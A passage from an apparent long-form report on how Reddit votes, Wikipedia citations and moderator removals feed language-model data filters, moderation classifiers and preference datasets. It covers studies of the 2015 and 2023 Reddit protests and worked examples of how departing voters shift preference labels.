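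P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · x̄))

The researchers scored every remaining document this way and kept the top 10%, which produced DCLM-Baseline, a corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens. About 100,000 Reddit threads therefore helped determine which web pages a model would learn from, out of many billions that were almost all unrelated to Reddit.

Suppose a brewery's website explains in a chatty paragraph why yeast produces gas, and a local newspaper reports that flour prices have risen. Nobody on ELI5 has voted on either page. The brewery's page probably shares more words and phrases with ELI5 answers, so it would score higher, even if the newspaper report were better written.

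Something like this seems to happen. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier trained in the same way and found well-written, informative pages that the classifier gave almost no chance of being high quality. The researchers suspect it had learned to treat news articles and other text not in question-and-answer form as poor. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) likewise describes the positive examples as mostly questions, answers and instructions, with little encyclopedic or book-like prose.

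Yet the filter worked well by the usual tests. Li, Fang and colleagues trained models with seven billion parameters on pages chosen with different positive examples, and averaged their results over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Positive examples for the classifier | Average score on 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 37.5 |
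| Wikipedia articles | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2, a public imitation of WebText | 34.7 |

The comparison does not separate ELI5's contribution from that of OpenHermes, so it does not show how much the Reddit votes helped. The strictness of the cutoff also mattered, as keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

If different people voted on ELI5, the classifier would probably change less than a preference model would. FastText uses only words and word pairs, so it cannot check whether an explanation is right. The classifier would hardly change if new voters preferred wrong explanations in the same friendly style, but it would change more if they began to favour jokes or one-line replies. If the number of votes fell, fewer threads would have a comment with 5 points, and the examples would come increasingly from the most popular questions. These are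 inferences, because Li, Fang and colleagues did not compare ELI5 threads from different periods.

In the same project, researchers replaced a third of the training text with material from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, books, scientific papers and code. This improved models trained on more loosely filtered web text. With one such corpus, C4, the score on the 22 tasks rose from 23.7 to 25.9, using smaller models than in the table. With DCLM-Baseline, the score fell from 31.1 to 29.9. For a corpus like DCLM-Baseline, a community may have more influence by providing the filter's examples than by having its own pages added.

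### Pages that Wikipedia cites

Wikipedia's volunteers have shaped corpora in a similar way through their choice of sources. For LLaMA, its 2023 language model, Meta trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages cited as references in Wikipedia articles from randomly chosen web pages, then discarded pages that the classifier did not classify as references.

An editor who adds a citation to a Wikipedia article adds a possible positive example for the classifier, and an editor who deletes a link to an unreliable site removes one. Cited pages include news reports, government documents and academic papers, so the classifier learns from a much wider range of writing than it would from Wikipedia's own articles, which Li, Fang and colleagues tested as the model of good text. One editor can add a citation without a vote, and it stays until another editor objects. If the editors who check sources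 left, poor references would accumulate slowly among millions of good ones, and the effect on a classifier trained on a random sample would probably take a long time to appear.

Wikipedia's style can affect filtering even when a developer doesn't use its pages as examples. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, relies on a classifier that predicts how a language model would rate a page's educational value from 0 to 5. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. The average rating rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from a score of 2 or less to passing the usual cutoff of 3.

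The two researchers take this as evidence of a bias towards Wikipedia's style. But they did not test any other tidy style, so the classifier may simply reward clear organisation. They also asked people to rate 100 of the pages whose ratings had changed most. The human ratings were on average 0.77 points lower than those of the language model that supplied the training labels, so part of the bias may come from that model.

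### Which current corpora still use these filters

Developers still use the ELI5 examples, both directly and through corpora they build on. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small language models, lists OpenHermes and ELI5 among the positive examples for its classifier, alongside educational material, AI-written textbook passages and selected web pages. Its developers then retrained the classifier repeatedly, using pages that each version had classified as good or bad as examples for the next. A preference learned from ELI5 could persist even if later rounds used few ELI5 threads.

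Other developers reuse the filtered text. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a corpus that draws on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, among others. A further classifier removes only about 3% of the English text. Text that the ELI5 filter kept out of DCLM-Baseline is also missing from that part of the new corpus. Li, Fang and colleagues list Nemotron-CC, from Nvidia, and Olmo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, among later projects that built on their benchmark or methods.

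Developers now combine several methods, as the institute did for its next model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pretraining on Dolma 3 Mix, a dataset of 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. The developers used a topic classifier and a fastText quality classifier to sort web pages into 480 groups, so they could choose how much to take from each. This is less drastic than a single cutoff, because a page on an underrepresented subject is compared mainly with other pages on that subject. A fastText filter reflects a community's taste only if its positive examples came from that community, so the use of fastText alone is not evidence that Reddit votes affected the selection.

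Olmo 3 also uses Reddit more directly. A later training stage, on 100 billion tokens, includes questions and answers that a language model wrote from Reddit threads. This rewriting removes the usernames, scores and most of the original wording. Moderators still influence the result, because a language model cannot rewrite a thread they removed before anyone copied it.

### Removals as labels for moderation classifiers

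A removal also records a moderator's judgement, and developers use these records to train classifiers that detect rule-breaking. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) describes one of the largest collections, with 4,605,947 comments that moderators removed between May 2016 and March 2017. The researchers saved all comments as users posted them, checked Reddit after 24 hours to see which ones moderators had removed, and retrieved the original text of those from their saved copies.

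The labelling rule is easy to apply at scale, but it counts any comment still up after 24 hours as acceptable, even if the moderators haven't seen it yet. When many moderators stop work at once, more rule-breaking comments stay up that long and would be labelled acceptable. The classifier would then learn looser standards than the community holds.

Removals can also reflect criteria that a community's written rules do not mention. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tried to extract such criteria from moderation data on 97 subreddits. If moderators routinely removed complaints about their own decisions as off-topic, for example, a classifier trained on those removals could learn to flag criticism of moderators, which members write during governance disputes.

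Old labels can stay in use for years. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a moderation system trained on Reddit removals from May 2016 to February 2017, with 10,000 comments from each of seven subreddits. The data showed which comments moderators had removed but not why, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify which rule each one broke. When they checked its answers, 87% were correct. The labels therefore combine decisions volunteers made almost a decade earlier with GPT-4o's predictions of their reasons.

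More recent datasets link each decision to a particular rule. The dataset in *PLURULE* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2025) has 13,371 examples covering 2,885 rules in 1,989 subreddits, and draws on moderators' own comments in the Pushshift archive. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) used this dataset to test whether past decisions help a model apply the rules. Showing the model similar earlier cases raised its score by 12.35 points in six large communities, including r/changemyview, and by 5.20 points in a test across more communities. Moderators evidently know things that the written rules leave out, and their past decisions supply some of that knowledge.

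Google's Jigsaw unit, which develops tools for online discussion, ran a public competition on the same problem in 2025. Entrants had to predict the probability that a Reddit comment broke a given rule. TheJoAI's *Jigsaw*, a summary of the contest, puts the total prize money at $100,000 and describes the data as moderated comments paired with "hypothetical rules". The labels therefore recorded whether a comment broke a rule supplied by the organisers, which is slightly different from whether moderators in the comment's own community had removed it for breaking that rule.

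*Classifying Community Rule Violations with Transformers* (Patil, 2025), one entrant's account of the task, gives "No Advertising" and "No Legal Advice" as sample rules. Patil joined each rule to the comment and trained a small language model on the combined text. In five trials on held-out examples, the model ranked a random violation above a random acceptable comment between 83% and 89% of the time. Because the model reads the rule along with the comment, moderators could in principle reword a rule without collecting thousands of new removals, though the model would still apply the rule based on its training examples.

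### Which routes react to an exodus

These routes differ greatly in how soon a change among volunteers could reach new training data.

| Route | What has to happen first | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit text copied in real time | Members post less or write differently | Immediate, but later removals have little effect |
| Reddit text and scores copied a day or more later | Moderators remove less, or different people vote | Days to weeks |
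| Stack Exchange data dump | The company makes a new dump | About three months |
| Minimum score for links | The developer collects links and scores again | Depends on the developer |
| Classifier trained on ELI5 or on pages Wikipedia cites | The developer collects new examples and retrains it | Often years, or never |
| Classifier trained on removals | The developer collects new removals and retrains it | Often years |
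| Moderation model that consults past cases | Someone adds recent decisions to the cases | As soon as they are added |

The DataComp-LM pool contains only web pages that Common Crawl collected before 2023, so DCLM-Baseline cannot contain anything written during or after that year's disputes. A developer who trains on it in 2026 still gets text from before the protests, filtered using ELI5 votes cast no later than mid-2024.

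A developer can also run the old classifier on newly collected pages. An exodus would then change the pages available but not the standard for choosing them. The classifier would hide some of the damage by rejecting many low-quality posts that the departed moderators would have removed. It would be much less help against a fluent wrong answer, which the departed members might have voted down or corrected.

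## Who leaves in a dispute: Reddit in 2015 and 2023

A dispute can change a site's votes and text only if it changes who takes part, so it matters which members leave. Researchers tracked thousands of accounts after two large Reddit protests, in 2015 and 2023, to see who left. Both times, moderators closed thousands of subreddits and many users said they were leaving, but most stayed.

### The 2015 protest

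Two decisions by Reddit led to the unrest of summer 2015. On June 10, the company banned five communities for hate speech and for antagonizing other subreddits. On July 2, it dismissed Victoria Taylor, its director of communications, without warning the moderators of r/IAmA, who depended on her to run the forum's question-and-answer sessions. They closed r/IAmA, and by the end of the day moderators had closed 2,278 subreddits in protest at poor communication and inadequate tools.

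*Going Dark* (2016), Matias's study of the protest, counted 52,735 active subreddits, so only about 4% joined. But some of those that joined had millions of members, and Reddit agreed to negotiate. Such protests were rare. The Social Media Collective's summary of the research (2016) lists only four cases in which users took collective action against a major American platform, including a 2008 strike by writers at the political site DailyKos.

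In *User Migration in Online Social Networks*, Newell, Jurgens and colleagues (2016) measured activity on Reddit and 21 rival sites using their public posts and comments. Activity on several rivals jumped after each of the two decisions, then mostly subsided, though a few sites stayed busier than before. The volume of posts and comments on Reddit barely changed.

To follow individuals, the researchers looked for the same uncommon username on Reddit and a rival site. Two accounts called "pizza wizard 1024" probably belong to one person, while two called "Michael" probably don't. Eight annotators then compared matched pairs of accounts with random pairs, without seeing the usernames, and picked the pair that looked more alike. If 60 of every 100 matches were correct, annotators should pick the matched pair about 80 times: 60 times because one person wrote both accounts, and 20 of the other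 40 times by luck. Working backwards from the annotators' choices, the researchers estimated that at least 60% of their matches were correct. The resulting counts are therefore rough:

- 1,895 *migrants* were more active on a rival site than on Reddit for at least two weeks.
- 7,289 *dual citizens* stayed active on a rival site for more than a week, but not consistently more active there than on Reddit.
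- 11,176 *tourists* had one burst of activity on a rival site and did not return.

Reddit had 16.9 million active users in the period, so the migrants were about one in 9,000. The true share was probably higher, because this method misses anyone who changed usernames.

The migrants had been less active on Reddit than the dual citizens and tourists. Newell and colleagues suggest that well-established members had more to lose by leaving. But on Voat, the most popular destination, migrants posted and commented 82% more than they had on Reddit, so their past activity was a poor guide to what they could contribute. Some users said their contributions got more attention on a smaller site.

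People who cut back on Reddit also had different opinions from those who stayed. The researchers surveyed 267 people across several sites. Half of those who had reduced their use of Reddit disapproved of its ban on r/FatPeopleHate, compared with 27% of those who still used it regularly. Respondents chose to take part, and many came from Voat, so these percentages don't describe Reddit's users as a whole. But they suggest that the departures of 2015 left Reddit with voters slightly more favourable to strict rules, and so that an exodus doesn't always remove the people who care most about enforcing a site's rules.

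The study cannot separate the effects of the moderators' protest from those of the bans. Several banned communities moved to Voat together, and their members were angry about censorship rather than moderators' tools. In almost 3,000 comments comparing the sites, users said little about the quality of moderation. Users seem to have left mainly over how Reddit's management handled free speech, and those who went back did so mainly for Reddit's many specialised forums.

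### The 2023 protest

The 2023 dispute was about Reddit's application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software read the site and post to it. Independent developers had used it to build mobile apps, which many moderators preferred because they were faster and had more features than Reddit's own app, according to CJR's *Reddit goes to war with its volunteer moderators* (2023). The main events were:

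- **April 18:** Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of the API, which had been free. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, gave AI companies' free use of Reddit's data as the main reason.
- **May 31:** Christian Selig, who developed an app called Apollo, said the new price would cost about $20 million a year. The rate was $0.24 per 1,000 requests. On June 8, Selig announced that Apollo would close.
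- **June 12:** Moderators began a planned 48-hour blackout by making their subreddits private. Nearly 7,200 had gone dark by mid-morning in New York, according to Morris (2023), in *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*.
- **Later in June:** Many subreddits stayed closed after the 48 hours. Reddit wrote to their moderators suggesting that it would remove them if they did not reopen, as Platformer's *What we're learning from the Reddit blackout* reported. It later gave some of them 48 hours to state their plans, then told them they had to reopen, according to Techdirt's *Reddit Ramps Up Its Threats To Protesting Mods, As Ad Buyers Leave*.
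- **July 1:** The new prices took effect, and Apollo and several other apps stopped working. A few survived by charging subscriptions or because Reddit exempted them as accessibility tools.

Platformer cites an estimate that Reddit's traffic fell 6.6% in the week of the blackout. More than a third of the participating subreddits were still private about a week after it began, and organisers later counted over 3,000 that remained inactive, according to WNYC Studios' *The Battle to Save Reddit*. Huffman compared the moderators to "landed gentry" who passed their positions on without an election. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) notes that Reddit replaced the moderators of some large subreddits that refused to reopen.

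Reddit did not give way on the price, and in 2024 it made another blackout much harder. Under a rule described in EMARKETER's *Reddit takes steps to avoid user blackouts, protecting ad space*, moderators must ask the company before making a public community private, unless it has fewer than 5,000 members or is less than 30 days old. In Hirschman's terms, this weakens voice without making exit any harder, so moderators who object to a future decision have fewer ways to protest without quitting. *From Volunteerism to Corporatization* (Schmitz and Samory, 2025) compares participation in the two blackouts and treats both as part of a longer struggle over who controls Reddit, which would make further disputes likely.

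### What happened to users of the closed apps

Waltenberger and colleagues studied the users whom the 2023 change affected most directly. Reddit's data does not show which app someone used to write a comment, but each app had its own subreddit, where people reported faults and suggested features. So the researchers listed everyone who posted in the subreddits for Apollo, Sync, Boost, Reddit is Fun, Infinity or Joey between January and November 2023. They found 9,125 users and collected the 5,356,382 comments they made across Reddit in those months.

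They then compared February to May with August to November, leaving out June and July, the months of protest and shutdown. They counted people as daily active users if they posted or commented on a given day, and the figures are daily averages.

| Group and measure | February to May | August to November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users: daily active users | 3,263 | 2,548 | −22% |
| App users: comments per day | 17,404 | 14,610 | −16% |
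| App users who had threatened to leave: daily active users | 75 | 41 | −45% |
| App users who had threatened to leave: comments per day | 463 | 273 | −41% |
| Everyone in ten large subreddits: daily active users | 127,200 | 126,725 | −0.4% |

Daily active users fell by between 13% (Infinity) and 34% (Reddit is Fun). The fall was 24% for Apollo, by far the largest group. The researchers searched for typical phrases to find people who had threatened to leave, then checked the results by hand. They counted statements such as "Without Apollo I'm likely to leave Reddit", but not vaguer complaints. Activity among the people who made these threats fell about twice as much as among the other app users, but more than half of it continued.

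According to the paper's abstract, 22% of the app users "permanently left Reddit", but the 22% is a fall in daily activity. A drop from 100 daily commenters to 78 could mean that 22 people left, or that all 100 now skip about a day and a half each week. The dates of users' last comments are better evidence of departure. On June 30, 331 users made their last comment, compared with about six on a normal day. Another 4% of the sample, or about 365 people, stopped in the following two weeks. Together these groups come to about 700 people, or 8% of the sample. Daily active users fell by 715, so these departures could explain almost all of the fall only if nearly everyone who left had been commenting every day.

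Some of the decline would probably have happened without the shutdown. If six users a day make their last comment, more than 1,000 are lost in six months, and the study has no comparison group of similar people who used Reddit's own app. But the sample also includes people who posted in an app's subreddit only after July 1. They were still on Reddit then, so including them makes the loss look smaller.

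The table also shows that daily comments per active user rose after the shutdown, from 5.3 to 5.7 among the app users and from 6.2 to 6.6 among those who had threatened to leave. These averages would probably have fallen if the heaviest commenters had left in the greatest numbers. The rise could mean that lighter commenters were more likely to leave or that the people who stayed commented more, but the published totals cannot separate these explanations.

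The ten large subreddits were those most popular with the app users, including r/askreddit, r/politics and r/technology. Their total activity did not change significantly (*p* = 0.74), but the test could not have detected a loss the size of the one in the sample. Even if all 715 missing daily users had been active in these subreddits, the total would have fallen by only 0.6%. The reported averages and day-to-day variation are compatible with anything from a fall of about 3,300 daily users to a rise of about 2,300. This range is too narrow because it treats each day as independent. Four of the ten subreddits are about sport, so their activity also changes with the season.

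Someone who deleted an account in protest and came back under a new name would count as a departure. To check for this, the researchers counted first-time commenters in the ten subreddits and found no significant change in the weeks after the shutdown.

The data have other limits. People can post in an app's subreddit without using the app, though the researchers read several hundred comments and thought this was rare. The data exclude private subreddits and people who read without posting. The study did not observe votes or count moderators separately. Its data end in November 2023, five months after the shutdown, so it would miss members who lost interest gradually.

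Waltenberger and colleagues draw two conclusions about why so many people stayed. The first, that changing apps was much easier than changing sites, fits their results. The second is that moderators, rather than angry app users, drove the protest and made discontent look more widespread than it was. This is plausible because only moderators could close a subreddit, but the study did not measure what users thought of the protest.

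### How many moderators left

There seems to be no public count of how many moderators resigned in 2023, how many Reddit removed, and how many kept the title but stopped working. About 60,000 moderators were active each day at the end of that year, according to Statista's *Number of Reddit Inc. employees and unpaid content moderators*, which takes the figure from Reddit's stock-market filing. The estimate of 21,522 active moderators in 2020, described earlier, used a different definition, so the two figures do not show that the number almost tripled. Even a comparable figure from early 2023 would not show how many had left, because the total would stay the same if 5,000 beginners replaced 5,000 experienced moderators.

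The number of posts and comments that moderators removed also hardly changed. Reddit's *Transparency Report* for January to June 2023 says they removed 1.96% of 4.4 billion items, or about 86 million. In the second half of the year they removed 83.5 million, about 3% fewer, according to Statista's *Number of pieces of content removed on Reddit*. Rajamani's *The Reddit Blackout* points out that bots carry out most removals, so these figures are weak evidence that the moderators stayed.

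Counting the names on each subreddit's list of moderators would not solve the problem. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a survey of 110 moderators from 100 subreddits, found that 59% of the subreddits listed between two and ten moderators, but warns that some of those listed may be inactive. Li and colleagues found that the work is spread unevenly, so one person in a team of four may do nearly all of it. If that person stops moderating but keeps the title, the list does not change. One person's departure can also affect several communities, since respondents moderated a median of two subreddits and one was active in 64.

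The same survey suggests why changes to tools may affect experienced moderators most. Moderators who used Old Reddit, an earlier version of the website that many extend with outside tools, had moderated for 7.1 years on average. Users of the newer website had moderated for 4.7 years, and users of the mobile app for 4.3. The survey took place after the protest, so it does not include moderators who had already left.

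### Small communities

Losing a few moderators should matter most in small communities, but the 2023 studies provide little evidence about those communities. Ten of the site's busiest subreddits could be unharmed while many subreddits with one or two active moderators declined.

Rajamani, with the research group GroupLens, set out to study the blackout's effects on forums where people seek support, and called those effects "unexplored". They were hard to measure in the first attempts. r/Depression did not join the blackout, and none of its posts from those two days mentioned it. But the most common words were the placeholders "deleted" and "removed", so any discussion of the protest may have disappeared. r/SocialAnxiety did join, and the download contained no posts from the days it was closed.

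Rajamani then chose 12 support forums to compare, six that had joined the blackout and six that had not. Half of each group dealt with mental health. Rajamani planned to fit one trend to each forum's activity before June 12 and another to its activity afterwards, and to look for a sudden break between them. A break only in the forums that closed would point to the blackout itself, while a break in all 12 would suggest a sitewide cause, such as the loss of the apps a few weeks later. With so few forums, the comparison could detect only large effects. It would also measure the effect of closing a forum for two days, not the effect of permanently losing a moderator.

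### Two readings of the same totals

The protest may have left Reddit essentially intact. Huffman took this view during the blackout, which he treated as the work of a few moderators who did not represent ordinary users. Reddit (2024) reported 82.7 million daily users in the first quarter of 2024, 37% more than a year earlier, which is consistent with his view. But that figure counts all visitors, most of whom write nothing.

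The totals may instead conceal the loss of Reddit's most committed members. A commentary from UTS (2023), an Australian university, argues that the company misjudged its effect on a small but crucial group, the moderators and people who create much of the content. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. 9to5Mac (2023) reports that about 5,000 people from r/malefashionadvice moved to the chat service Discord, and that former moderators said they included many of the forum's most prolific posters. But those moderators were urging people to move, so they had a reason to emphasize who had joined them.

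A count of active users could easily miss this kind of loss. Suppose 1,000 people use the baking forum each day, and 20 regulars write 30% of the replies. If ten regulars leave and ten newcomers arrive, the number of users stays at 1,000, but the forum loses about 15% of its replies and perhaps a larger share of its knowledge about sourdough.

The two account-level studies count against the simplest version of this argument. In 2015, the people who moved had been less active than those who tried a rival site and kept using Reddit. In 2023, average comments per active user rose among the app users. Heavy commenters therefore do not seem to have left in unusually large numbers. This doesn't rule out that moderators did, because someone can spend hours removing spam and settling arguments while writing few comments. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University and a moderator of r/AskHistorians,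 told CNBC that if Reddit forced moderators out, fewer people might volunteer in future, and spam and harassment would increase.

Researchers would need to follow individual accounts for a year or more before and after the dispute to decide between the readings. They would need to know which accounts belonged to moderators, how long each person had been a member and how much each had contributed, and to compare subreddits that joined the blackout with similar ones that did not. If Reddit stayed intact, moderators and long-standing members should have left at about the same rate as everyone else. If the totals hide a loss, more experienced members should have left at higher rates, especially in the protesting subreddits, and newer accounts should have taken their place. Moderation logs that separate people from bots would show whether people did less moderation even where the number of removals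 did not fall.

*Reddit blackout announcements* (2024) preserves the pinned posts of 5,351 subreddits from June 11 and 12, 2023, which helps identify the communities that took part. According to its documentation, the new API prices have made such collection unaffordable for researchers without outside funding. *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) reports that Reddit will end the remaining public API access in March 2027 and that developers must move their apps and bots to the company's own platform. About 14,000 apps had registered by early October, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). The end of public access affects many moderators' bots and could cut off archives such as Arctic Shift, which supplied the data for the 2023 study.

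Outside researchers with a complete archive of posts would still have to infer from changes in scores whether the people who left had voted differently from those who stayed.

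## How ratings shift when some raters leave

When voters leave a site and each answer gets fewer votes, luck plays a larger part in which answer comes out ahead, so the labels on preference pairs become noisier. If the people who left also had different tastes from those who stayed, the remaining votes reflect a different preference. Collecting more votes from the people who remain does not correct this shift in preference.

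### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. On the baking forum, someone asks why their loaves keep collapsing. Answer A carefully explains several possible causes, while answer B confidently names one. Each voter picks one of the two. Half the voters are veterans, meaning long-standing members, who pick A with probability 0.8. The others pick A with probability 0.4. A's expected share of the votes is

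0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60

Now suppose that 45% of the veterans leave, while everyone else stays and nobody's taste changes. (Daily activity fell by the same share among the Reddit app users who had threatened to leave in 2023.) Of every 1,000 original voters, 275 veterans and 500 others remain. The veterans' share of the voters falls from 50% to 275/775, or 35.5%, and A's expected share becomes

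0.355 × 0.8 + 0.645 × 0.4 = 0.542

The 5.8-percentage-point drop equals the 14.5-point fall in the veterans' share multiplied by the difference in taste between the groups (0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4).

Suppose a developer trains a preference model on many pairs like this one and treats every vote as a separate comparison. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting score gap is the logarithm of A's share divided by B's:

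- Before the departures: log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41
- After the departures: log(0.542/0.458) = 0.17

The model still ranks A higher, but A's lead has shrunk by more than half.

Most of the recipes described earlier keep only one label per pair, which goes to the answer with more votes. With 21 votes, A wins if it gets at least 11. If *p* is A's expected share, the probability of this is

P(A wins) = Σ C(21, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(21 − *k*), summed from *k* = 11 to 21

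Here C(21, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 21 voters. The result is about 83% when *p* is 0.60 and about 65% when *p* is 0.542. But the departures also reduce the number of votes from 21 to about 16. The table uses 17 because an odd number rules out ties.

| Votes cast | No veterans gone (60% prefer A) | 45% of veterans gone (54% prefer A) | 80% of veterans gone (47% prefer A) |
|---|---|---|---|
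| 5 | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| 17 | 80% | 64% | 39% |
| 21 | 83% | 65% | 38% |
| 201 | over 99% | 88% | 17% |

In this example, changing the mix of voters lowers A's chance of winning far more than losing votes does. Going from 21 votes to 17 with the old mix lowers it from 83% to 80%, while keeping 21 votes and changing the mix lowers it to 65%.

Keeping only the winner of each vote also exaggerates the majority's preference. A model trained on many labels, each decided by 21 votes, would have a score gap of about 1.55 before the departures and 0.63 afterwards, compared with 0.41 and 0.17 for a model trained on single votes.

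The expected label flips from A to B when veterans make up less than a quarter of the voters, because at exactly a quarter A's share is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.50. With the 500 others still voting, this happens when fewer than 167 of the original 500 veterans remain, meaning more than two thirds have left. Beyond that point, extra votes make the label more likely to favour B, as the last column shows.

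Many real threads have too few votes for the larger numbers in the table to apply. Wang and colleagues found that most Stack Exchange questions have only one reply, so they have no pair of answers to compare. If only two people vote on A and B, the answers tie about half the time under either mix, and a tie produces no label. A fall in voting therefore also shrinks the dataset, most of all on quiet subjects.

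### Methods that use the number of votes

A developer can keep some of the information that a simple label discards. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives an example from the SHP dataset, in which a baker asks whether other people also cut the sugar in recipes. The top reply, which explains how sugar balances the richness of a cheesecake, has a score of 101, while three others have scores of 15, 14 and 9.

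Their method, vote-based preference optimization (VPO), replaces the label with an estimated probability that people prefer the first answer:

target = (*v*₁ + *c*) / (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + 2*c*)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two vote counts. The researchers set the constant *c* to 1, which in effect adds one vote to each side. The target probability is 0.91 for 101 votes against 9, but only 0.52 for 15 against 14. Training fits the model to this probability instead of treating the winner as certainly better.

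When counts fall but the ratio stays the same, the extra votes pull the target closer to 0.5. A 12–8 split gives 0.59, and a 3–2 split gives 0.57. VPO treats fewer votes as weaker evidence, which is sensible if the only problem is noise, but it cannot detect a change of raters. In the worked example, going from 21 votes to 17 lowers the average target from 0.591 to 0.589 with the old mix of raters, and to 0.538 with the new mix.

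Rosset and colleagues used vote counts differently in their Stack Exchange model. They used log₁₀ of the ratio between two answers' vote counts to set how far ahead the better answer's score should be. Halving both counts doesn't change this lead, so the rule ignores the loss of evidence that VPO takes into account. But a change in who votes can still change the lead, which falls from 0.18 to 0.07 at the expected shares in the worked example. They also dropped questions unless at least one answer had 30% more upvotes than another. A has 50% more votes than B before the departures and 18% more afterwards, so at those shares the question would be dropped.

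The evidence that VPO improves a language model is mixed. Cho and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. On one set of general prompts, Meta's LLaMA 7B won 55% of comparisons when trained with VPO and 33% when trained with the standard method that VPO modifies. A smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, won 57% and 56%, a difference within the margin of error. LLaMA 7B also won 52% when trained with a method that made every label less certain by the same amount, without using vote counts. Much of its gain with VPO may therefore have come from making labels less certain rather than from using the votes.

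VPO also uses Reddit scores as if they were vote counts. A comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes has the same score as one with 10 upvotes and no downvotes, so the formula treats a heavily disputed comment as one that few people rated.

### Why early votes count for more

The calculations so far treat votes as independent, but voters can often see the current score. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether seeing the score changes how people vote. In a five-month experiment on an unnamed news-discussion site similar to Reddit, they randomly gave some comments an upvote and others a downvote, and left a control group alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Without random assignment, they could not have separated the effect of a high early score from the quality of the comment.

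The next person to see a comment with the artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than to upvote an untreated comment. The artificial upvote also raised a comment's final rating by 25% on average. An artificial downvote led to more downvotes, but other readers responded with corrective upvotes that roughly cancelled them out. Upvotes led to herding, the tendency to follow earlier votes, in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, information technology or general news.

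A change in who voted does not seem to explain the result. Taylor (2013) summarizes the experiment in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* and reports little evidence that the artificial votes attracted different kinds of people. The votes drew more attention to the comments, but at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

A similar experiment on Reddit itself gave a different pattern. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on new posts and comments between September 2013 and January 2014, waiting up to an hour before each vote, and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average. For comments, which supply the answers in Reddit preference pairs, the average score did not reliably rise after an upvote but fell 37% after a downvote. A few comments with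 enormous scores make these averages unstable, and some of the paper's other statistical tests did find an effect of upvotes on comments. Both experiments show that one early vote can change the final score, but they differ on whether upvotes or downvotes have the larger effect.

On Stack Exchange, early votes also affect later ones by changing an answer's position, because the site normally sorts answers by score and readers pay more attention to those at the top. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate these influences without an experiment by using instrumental variables, which are outside factors assumed to affect the votes only through the influence under study. By their estimates, ordinary regression overstates the direct effect of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understates the effect of position by a factor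 of up to 1.9. The size of each effect varied between sites. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that voters rely more on the order of answers as the number of answers grows.

Herding gives early voters extra influence. To illustrate with the worked example, suppose that each later voter copies the first vote with probability 0.2 and otherwise votes as before, with the old mix of voters. A wins about 85% of the time if a veteran casts the first of 21 votes, but about 59% if someone else does. Without copying, the figures would be 85% and 80%. Replacing the veteran who votes first can therefore affect the result more than losing four votes later.

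These studies did not measure whether veterans tend to vote first, but it seems likely, since someone who checks a forum several times a day sees more new answers. If so, the veterans' share of all votes understates their influence on the labels, and their departure would change the ratings more than the worked example suggests. Herding also makes a large score weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the 21 voters were partly following the first few. VPO's formula assumes independent votes, so it would treat such a score as more certain than it is.

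### What a single score averages away

A preference model gives each answer one number, even when the raters disagree about what makes an answer good. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what this number represents. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, including who the rater was. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, standard Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count:

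BC(*a*) = the average, over all answers *b*, of P(a random rater prefers *a* to *b*)

With only two answers, this puts the majority's choice first, as in the worked example. The probability weights raters by how many comparisons they supply, so when veterans leave, their weight falls. Neither the training program nor the finished model records this change.

Averaging votes also discards how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college and has mostly high-income users. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose 20% of users each gain 10 units of benefit from the information and 80% each lose 1 unit to the inconvenience. The average user gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but 80% of users would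 vote against including the information. Similarly, a few bakers might care a lot about a warning that most readers find tedious, and their votes would not show how much they cared.

With three or more answers, the ranking can also depend on which answers moderators leave up. Suppose 60% of voters rank A first, B second and C, a joke answer, last, while 40% rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each rival 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and the model ranks B first. If a moderator removes the joke, A comes first. In practice, a preference model learns patterns across many threads instead of fitting each one exactly, so the effect in any one thread would be less clear-cut.

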